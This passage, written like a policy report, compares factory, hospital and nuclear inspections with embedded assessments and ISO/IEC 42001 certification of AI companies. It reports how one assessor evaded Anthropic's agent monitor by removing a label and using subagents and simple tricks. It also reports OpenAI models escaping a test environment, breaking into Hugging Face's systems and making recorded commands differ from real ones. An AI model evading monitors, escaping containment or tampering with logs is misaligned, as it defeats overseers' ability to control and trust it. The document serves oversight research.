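Random inspections worked in California but did little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the Indian regulator was already visiting many of its worst plants, so the experiment measured the value of additional visits elsewhere, while the Californian study compared inspected firms with firms that had not been selected. The incentives also differed, because a firm that prevents injuries saves on compensation, whereas a factory that cleans up its waste mostly bears the cost while its neighbours get the benefit.

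Discretion helps when inspectors have some idea where the worst problems are and choose what to inspect on that basis. FAA inspectors also had discretion, but tended to use it to visit the parts of the factory they already knew. The Indian result therefore does not mean that inspectors should always follow their own judgement.

### Hospitals during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals (or certifies them, in the stricter terms used for AI assessors). Its inspectors visit unannounced every 18 to 36 months and watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes. Hospitals that do badly can lose their accreditation.

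Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, used unannounced hospital inspections to measure how care changes under observation. They studied 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, comparing about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The patients were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

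Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection week had died, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 800 admissions. The 95% confidence interval was 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. To test whether chance explained the result, they shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real gap was larger than 99.5% of the gaps in the shuffled data. The effect was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell by about 6% in relative terms.

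Mortality returned to normal soon after the inspectors left, Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School. The researchers found no significant change in the measures most closely tied to what inspectors check, such as hospital infections. They suspect that staff were generally more alert during inspections, but the cause remains unclear.

An assessor who visited only during those weeks would have seen slightly better care than patients usually receive. The difference was small, but the study measured deaths, which depend on much more than staff behaviour. Visible habits such as hand-washing could have changed much more while inspectors were watching.

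There is less agreement on whether accreditation improves hospitals in the long run. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. A later study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, found no significant improvement in safety or effectiveness, and found that mortality was possibly higher.

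### What carries over to AI companies

The Boeing case is the closest to an AI company, since aircraft manufacturing also involves a few large firms, complicated products and strong pressure to deliver. An AI engineer's equivalent of the mechanic's ruler might be a private script that calculates a safety score in a way nobody has approved. The official test procedure would not mention the script, so an assessor would be more likely to find it by asking the engineer to run the test and watching each step.

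An AI assessor could easily repeat the FAA's record-keeping failures. A national AI safety body that records only the breaches it finds won't know which teams and types of release it has never examined. It should also hesitate to call a breach isolated if every model goes through the same release procedure.

The number of companies makes a bigger difference. There are too few frontier AI developers for a regulator to randomly assign hundreds of them to inspection, but a national body with enough staff could inspect them all. Inspectors would then have to choose the right team or release within each company, rather than the right plant, as in India. It would make sense to aim most checks at releases that look risky and pick the rest at random, since random checks can reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

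Researchers could also adapt the hospital study to a single company. An assessor could visit in randomly chosen weeks and use system logs to check whether safety reviewers got more time in those weeks than in others. Suppose reviewers receive test results too late for 20% of releases in normal weeks and 10% in weeks when an assessor is present. The assessor would need about 200 releases from each kind of week to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A company could supply enough releases if it makes hundreds of small changes a year, but not if it counts only major launches.

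AI companies also change faster than most factories. The fall in injuries in California lasted for years, perhaps because a guard fitted to a machine stays useful as long as the machine does. But an AI company may replace its model, testing software and release team within a year. Boeing's rules for first article inspections require a new inspection after certain changes, such as a new design or a move to another factory, however recent the last one was. An AI assessor could likewise return whenever a company changes its release procedure or gives a model new kinds of tools.

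The measure of success is the hardest thing to transfer to AI. Levine and colleagues could count injuries, and Barnett and colleagues could count deaths, although the latter needed 1.7 million admissions to detect a small effect. The worst harms from frontier AI are rare or have not happened, so an assessor can't count them to show that inspections prevent them. In practice, an assessor can instead count lapses in procedure, such as releases without a genuine sign-off, but nobody has shown how closely such lapses predict serious harm from AI.

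Counting lapses has the same problem as the injury logs. If an AI company reports 10 incidents in the year before an inspection and 40 in the year after, its practice may have got worse, or its staff may have started recording more of what happens. The Californian researchers avoided this problem by using insurance claims, which inspections did not affect in the same way. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be logs that the deployment system creates automatically, if the company kept them in the same way before and after the inspection.

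## Assessors working inside AI companies

Most inspectors in those older industries only visited, but some regulators station staff on site for months or years. US meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and the regulator of US national banks keeps staff permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, GovAI, 2026). In 2026, AI companies began to admit outsiders in a somewhat similar way. An embedded assessor works inside a company with access close to an employee's, which is currently the closest available approach to directly observing how an AI company governs itself.

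### Resident inspectors and the Davis-Besse reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and now has at least two at each plant. These resident inspectors watch maintenance work and safety tests, sit in on the operator's planning meetings and read its records of reported problems. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves them to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they check.

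In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked at the plant.

The hole was hard to see because acid deposits covered it and staff can examine the lid properly only during a shutdown. But there were signs elsewhere. Rust kept clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, and workers repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of such signs without recognising their importance. The operator later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC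 about earlier inspections of the lid.

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had access to the plant and the backing of a powerful regulator, but they missed the damage because they didn't connect what they saw. An assessor at an AI company might likewise notice that staff had started closing safety alerts within seconds, but not recognise this as a sign of a problem. The Davis-Besse failure alone can't show how many faults resident inspectors catch at other plants.

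### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when models are released. This suits governance better than a test before launch, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. However, the companies' answers to the questionnaire were self-reported.

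METR sent each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. They could not veto the whole public report. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers therefore can't tell which conclusions had supporting context removed.

METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their own use of computing power. A company that tracks it poorly might not notice an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) running without permission.

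The most specific findings came from a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, which Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. It also missed subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a task. Simple tricks reliably fooled the models doing the checking, even when they had been warned about the attack.

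Anthropic fixed the subagent fault within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR thought the labelling fault would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a reviewer reading a description of the monitoring system would probably have missed it. But in its account of the pilot, METR does not mention any check on what staff did with the alerts, which is the more important half of the system for organisational governance.

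The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices in July and August to investigate how the models had behaved. They had planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

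The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found that agents had used techniques to make the recorded commands differ from the real ones. This seriously complicates direct assessment, because auditors normally trust an automatic log over a person's memory, but at an AI company the agents under investigation may be able to tamper with the log.

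The incident also shows that a reassuring figure can mislead. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which these models escaped. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such tests.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's METR team

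Before 2026, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in the argument because it wants to be an embedded assessor itself. But it is right about the timing, since the break-in happened during internal testing, when outside testers would not normally have had the model.

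In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

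OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but promised nothing as definite.

OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It wanted time to fix problems before the findings were published. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it, but harder to defend for a finding about governance. If an assessor learns that staff skip the safety sign-off when a launch is late, publishing this puts no systems at risk, and a delay mainly lets the company say that it has already dealt with the problem.

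Anthropic agreed in October to admit a METR team, and the change in publication rights may matter as much as the access. Anthropic could veto METR's earlier reviews outright, but Amodei's pledge allows only certain kinds of redactions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's recent work on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development has already caused concern in the field, so the company has allowed some uncomfortable conclusions to be published.

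### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, each with a quite different job. OpenAI presented its agreements with them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord on AI.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control mechanisms meant to constrain them or their successors. In the first stage, OpenAI says it will provide selected models (including unreleased ones), versions saved during training, training data, records of flagged behaviour and researchers who can explain them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information,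 including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

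This rule does little harm when the assessor is checking a technical fact, since they can usually find a log or run a test. It would be a much bigger obstacle to assessing governance. Suppose the safety reviewer in the release example tells an assessor that refusing to sign felt impossible. No log records that feeling, so the assessor could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it, or if the assessor could make the same case from dates, messages and other evidence.

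Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will start a six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, along with selected tests, many past transcripts and documents setting out the case for a model's safety.

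Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. The complete report, including those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes.

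METR and OpenAI plan two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results). METR sets its own priorities within that run. The second assessment, which they have agreed on only provisionally, would examine OpenAI's monitors.

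Goodfire will embed researchers at OpenAI who study the internal workings of models. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and OpenAI may well benefit from the work, but outsiders should not count it as an independent check, which Apollo's reports could be.

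The table compares the four assessments with the clearest published terms.

| Assessment | Time and people | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Monitoring of internal agents | Redaction of sensitive information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
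| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Redaction of confidential information; employees' statements need confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

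All four concern models and the systems around them. None is meant to establish who approves a release or whether a safety reviewer can refuse it. Embedded assessors may learn a good deal about this in passing, but their published terms don't require them to look into it.

### Is it an employee's access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other.

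Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with anyone else who approaches them. An unapproved employee who is worried about a release therefore can't raise the concern with them privately. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, for reasons the two sides dispute, may make staff more cautious still. One of the three had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

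OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for formal statements on what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

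Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI can show outsiders more than it ever has and still fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but insists that they don't meet the September pledge. "Employee-like" is a poor description of the terms, since a new employee at OpenAI can presumably message a colleague without asking permission.

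By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its own standards for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

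Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later, so the dispute may end well. Apollo's right to describe its conditions publicly has already been useful, because without it readers of the eventual report might have assumed that Apollo saw everything described in OpenAI's November announcement.

### Seven choices and GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a company and its assessors should settle before an assessment begins. Their recommendations cover the risks of a developer's internal use of AI, but most of the questions would apply equally to an assessment of release decisions.

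| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuous presence | Continuous presence |
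| When do assessments happen? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Written agreement on all four in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights |
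| Who hears serious concerns? | No set person, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or similar body; in time, government for the worst unresolved cases |

They propose that an assessor who asks for more information should get it unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. This would reverse the usual practice, in which the assessor has to justify the request. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides on each request. Companies should also publish which recommendations they will adopt and report their progress.

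The argument for a continuous presence is that AI companies change quickly. A company may give its agents new tools or alter its monitoring the week after an assessor leaves. An assessor who stays can check whether a repair still works a month later and doesn't have to negotiate a new contract after each incident. By this standard, Amodei's promise of ongoing access is much closer to the recommendation than OpenAI's fixed pilots.

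But long stays threaten independence, because assessors may come to like the people they check or hope to work for them. The NRC addresses this by rotating its inspectors. In AI, there may be too few qualified people to rotate, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers based outside the company should periodically review the embedded assessors' findings. Such reviews could also have helped at Davis-Besse, where someone who saw reports from many plants might have found the rust more surprising than the people on site did. Charnock and colleagues also favour a waiting period before an assessor can join the company or one of its competitors.

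The most valuable part of the design for governance is access to staff. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be able to attend meetings and read internal messages, partly to see whether release, escalation and incident decisions differ from the written process. With that access, an assessor at the company with the sign-off rule could, on the same day, read a manager's message asking for a shorter test summary, rather than having to reconstruct the week before a launch from forms.

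Staff can respond by moving sensitive discussions to channels that assessors can't see, much as some Dutch bank boards postponed awkward subjects. A continuous presence makes this harder to keep up, but staff can still talk privately away from the office.

### Apollo's claim-by-claim method

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more focused approach, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the assessors try to verify or falsify them and publish the results. Apollo designed the method for scheming, in which an AI model covertly subverts its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended.

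The OpenAI pilot applies the method to four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Testing claims in this way makes the assessor's conclusion clear to readers. If the assessor reports that the third claim is false, readers know that a model tried the behaviour in question, whereas a report that a company's safety work is "broadly sound" could mean many things.

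The argument over scope matters because an assessor can refute a claim with one counterexample, but can verify it only by looking nearly everywhere a counterexample might be. If Apollo sees one part of one model's training, finding a reward for subversion there would show that the first claim is false, but if it finds nothing, the reward could still be in the parts it didn't see. Nightingale makes the same complaint in a memo quoted by Faisal, calling the access insufficient to assess the claims that OpenAI and Apollo agreed on.

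Assessors could also use claims to assess governance. "No model reached our own staff this year without a safety sign-off" is a good claim, because a single entry in the deployment log would disprove it. To verify it, the assessor would need the complete log and evidence that nobody could deploy a model without it being logged. "Our reviewers can refuse a release" is harder to test, and the assessor would have to ask the company what it would accept as a counterexample.

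Letting the company choose the claims is risky, as PwC's assessments of Facebook showed. GovAI's broader design gives assessors more room to find things that nobody thought to make a claim about. The two approaches would probably work best together, with the report built around a list of claims and the assessor free to look beyond it.

### What embedding adds and what it costs

Nobody has yet compared embedded assessors with remote ones at the same company. The favourable evidence comes from two short engagements in which skilled people found real problems. A remote tester would probably have missed Anthropic's labelling fault. However, no study shows that embedding assessors reduces accidents, and the companies that first agreed to it may be more careful than the rest.

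Security can be a reason to have assessors work inside the company, even though companies worry that outsiders will leak secrets and an assessor in the building can overhear things well beyond the subject of the review. Remote access has its own risks, since the company has to expose sensitive systems over the internet to outside computers. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public AI models. An assessor who works on a company laptop in a company office has less that could be stolen this way, and the company can log what the assessor opens and check what leaves the building.

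Outside assessors can also confirm claims when a company can't publish the evidence. For example, a developer may be unwilling to release its training data to prove that nothing in it rewards deception. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that an independent assessor can examine the data and report only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the assessor instead of the company, which helps only if the assessor is free to report bad news.

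Some of the burden falls on the company, whose staff have to vet the assessors, set up their access and answer their questions. The company also takes on a legal risk, because a court may order it to hand over what the assessors wrote. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Only companies that volunteer for embedded assessment take on that risk, so Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary schemes could discourage well-meaning firms from taking part.

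Placing assessors inside companies also strains assessment groups, because the same few experts carry out tests before release. Six Apollo staff working at OpenAI for four months amounts to two years of one person's work, all on one company and one kind of risk.

### What an invited guest can't do

An embedded assessor without legal powers can work only with the company's permission. The assessor can't enter uninvited, insist on seeing a message or question an employee the company hasn't approved, and must leave if the company ends the agreement. The assessor also can't order the company to delay a release. A company that lies to the assessor may have breached its contract without breaking any law.

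A good agreement can make up for part of this. If assessors can publish what they asked for and what the company refused, a refusal at least causes the company some embarrassment. Access to the board lets the assessor bypass a manager who ignores a warning. Neither would help much against a company that had decided to hide something and was willing to accept the criticism.

A national AI safety body could take the role in one of three ways. Most simply, it could send its own staff with the company's consent, as the UK's AI Security Institute could already do if a developer agreed. Its staff would be financially independent of the company but could see only what the company allowed. A legislature could instead give the body a legal right to be on site, like the NRC's, as the SAFE AI Act would do in the United States. Or the body could leave the daily work to private assessors and step in when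 they reported a serious problem that the company wouldn't fix.

AI companies would need fewer resident assessors than nuclear plants do. Two at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would come to 18 people, half the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit. However, they would need support from specialists, and GovAI's paper says that the hardest assessments call for expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Governments would struggle to hire such people at public salaries. According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting groups such as Apollo. That argument is less persuasive because Apollo is not happy with its access.

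Another difficulty is that the EU's power of entry applies only within its borders, so a permanent government presence at the headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic would need a basis in American law or the company's consent.

The third arrangement looks the most practical for now because it uses the private assessors who already have the skills, though the contracts would have to change. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company and the assessor agree in advance how serious a concern must be before it goes to government, which body receives it and what the assessor must leave out of the report. They expect developers to resist this while the scheme is voluntary. The national body would also need the power to act on such a report, because a company that had refused the assessor could just as easily refuse an invitation to discuss the matter.

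## How an organisation is certified

A company that wants outsiders to trust its governance can pay a certifier to audit it against a published standard. This is more common than hosting an embedded assessor, which most such companies will never do. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It covers AI management systems. According to ISO (2025), such a system consists of the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for developing, providing or using AI, together with the processes for achieving them. Requiring a safety sign-off before releasing a model is one such process.

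ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifiers of all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of the rules from both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form on which applicants show how they meet each one.

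Suppose the company with the sign-off rule sells software that ranks job applicants. It has 300 employees and made fifteen releases last year, three of them without a form. Its customers have started asking for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Agreeing the scope

The company first tells the certifier which activities, sites and AI systems it wants the certificate to cover. It also draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls that apply to it. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the software runs in a rented data centre, the company's risk assessment must cover that arrangement.

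These rules should stop the company from certifying its hiring software while leaving out the team that tests it, but they seem to let it leave out an unrelated experimental model that only its staff use. A customer who reads "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" on the company's website would have to look up the scope to learn that the model was left out.

The certifier also asks in advance whether the company intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without that material, it must tell the company that the audit can't take place until they arrange access. This rule is stricter than the terms of OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, which allow the pilot to go ahead even if OpenAI refuses a request for more access.

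### How long the auditors stay

ISO/IEC 42006 sets out how certifiers should calculate the length of an audit. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the American audit firm Sensiba, gives figures that it attributes to the standard. These depend on how many people do work that affects the AI management system and on the company's role. A "producer", for example, is responsible for the whole life of an AI product, from design to deployment.

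| People in scope | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

The example company has 30 people who work on AI full time and 12 who work on it half time, which counts as six more. Its contractors add the equivalent of another four. That makes 40 people, so as a producer it needs 8.5 auditor days, or a little over four days for a team of two. Each yearly follow-up audit takes a third as long as the first, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, or about 2.8 auditor days. The total over the three years of a certificate would be about 14 auditor days.

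Fourteen days gives an assessor little time for the questions they would want to ask. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of a single monitoring system. The internal auditors who examined culture at Leeds Building Society needed at least 200 hours, or 25 working days, for their interviews alone.

Audit time also grows much more slowly than the number of staff. A producer with ten people gets half an auditor day per person, while one with 175 gets about 36 minutes per person. Some of this is reasonable, since a large company may have only one release procedure, but it also has more teams that could ignore that procedure.

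A certifier may divide the audit days among its auditors but may not reduce the total, and it must schedule extra time if it needs to check how the company has corrected a problem. Certifiers start from headcount, but under the general rules they also consider the company's complexity, the risks of its products and the results of earlier audits.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

The first stage is mostly a document review. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a large certifier, calls it a "document review and planning visit". The auditors study the company's AI policy, its risk assessment and the design of its controls, and judge whether it is ready for the second stage. They should also ask at this stage what "release" means in the sign-off rule.

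At the end of stage 1, the certifier tells the company about anything that might count as a failing in stage 2. It must also consider how much time the company needs to fix these problems. This is sensible if the aim is to improve the company, but it gives a company with poor records a chance to tidy them. If the auditors say they will want to see sign-off forms, somebody could fill in any missing ones before stage 2.

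Stage 2 is a direct assessment. The auditors evaluate whether the system works in practice and confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", as NABCB quotes the standard. They must use interviews, observation and a review of records, and verify what they learn before it counts as evidence. If the company works in shifts, they must consider what happens on each one, which the FAA's inspectors at Boeing mostly failed to do. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks.

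The certifier must agree the audit dates with the company, which also learns the auditors' names beforehand and can object to any of them. A guide accompanies each auditor unless both sides agree otherwise. The guide can arrange the interviews and watch the audit on the company's behalf, but must not interfere.

These courtesies suit a check of whether procedures exist and staff know them, but are much less suited to finding out whether the safety reviewer could refuse a launch in practice. A reviewer who feels unable to refuse is unlikely to admit it while a colleague from head office is in the room. An auditor who wants a frank answer should ask for the guide to leave, which the rules allow if the company agrees.

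### Findings and corrections

Auditors work from samples. If they pick five of the fifteen releases at random and ask for the forms, there is about a 26% chance (792 in 3,003) that all five come from the twelve releases with forms and the auditors miss the problem. The certifier has to warn the company, both in the closing meeting and in the report, that the audit relied on a sample.

If the auditors find that a form is missing, they record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a specific requirement) and the evidence for it. They cannot suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then be auditing their own advice on the next visit. The company has to work out why the form is missing, which might be that the deployment system does not require one, and propose a correction.

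The next step depends on how serious the nonconformity is. If it is minor, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it before issuing the certificate. If it is major, meaning it casts doubt on whether the system can do its job, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it. If the certifier can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. One lost form would probably be minor, while three unreviewed releases out of fifteen look more like a major nonconformity. But the auditors have to make that judgement, and they may have seen only one of the three.

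Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. This should make it harder for an auditor who has become friendly with the company to let it pass, although the decision-maker relies largely on what the auditor wrote.

### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate is valid for three years. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit on site at least once a calendar year, the first within twelve months of the decision to certify. These audits are shorter and do not have to cover the whole system. They focus on how the company operates, measures and improves its management system, and include a sample of the other controls. Auditors also check what the company did about earlier findings, how it handled complaints and what has changed.

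A company has to tell its certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, its key staff or the scope of its operations. The certifier can then return early, and may come unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change. If the company reports no changes and nobody complains, up to a year can pass before the certifier looks again, while the example company averages more than one release a month.

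In the third year the auditors examine the whole system again. If the company has not corrected a major failing by the time the certificate runs out, the certifier cannot renew it. The certifier must suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously breaks the requirements, or refuses to allow audits at the required intervals. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months, after which the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part of the business from its scope.

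The certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report is confidential unless the company agrees to release it. Without the report, a customer can't tell a company that passed easily from one that corrected several major failings a week before the decision.

### What certifiers must know

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs a university-level education, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The auditor must also have 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the technology and the customer's industry.

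One year of experience with AI systems is a modest requirement for someone judging a frontier developer's safety tests. The rules for team leaders are temporarily even weaker. A leader should have taken part in at least three audits to ISO/IEC 42001, but for up to two years after the standard's year of publication, three information security audits can count instead. This exception made sense in 2025, when hardly anyone had audited an AI management system.

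The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Certifiers may not advise their customers on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. They also may not outsource the certification audit to another firm. An accreditation body such as NABCB checks whether certifiers follow these rules, also starting with documents. The certifier lists on NABCB's form which of its procedures meets each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark each answer yes or no.

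### A certified company and a safe model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system within a stated scope. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest that the certifier has approved it. A certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit", in the words of the general standard.

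The auditors check whether the company has achieved its objectives for AI, but the company sets those objectives. A developer could decide it is willing to release models with dangerous abilities, document the decision, get the right people to sign it and follow its procedure exactly. It would then have a good claim to a certificate, however dangerous its models were.

Even a claim about the company's practice is only as reliable as the audit behind it. Older standards give some idea of how far a certified organisation's practice can depart from the standard. Aravind and Christmann, in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), studied facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Facilities that implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, though both held the same certificate.

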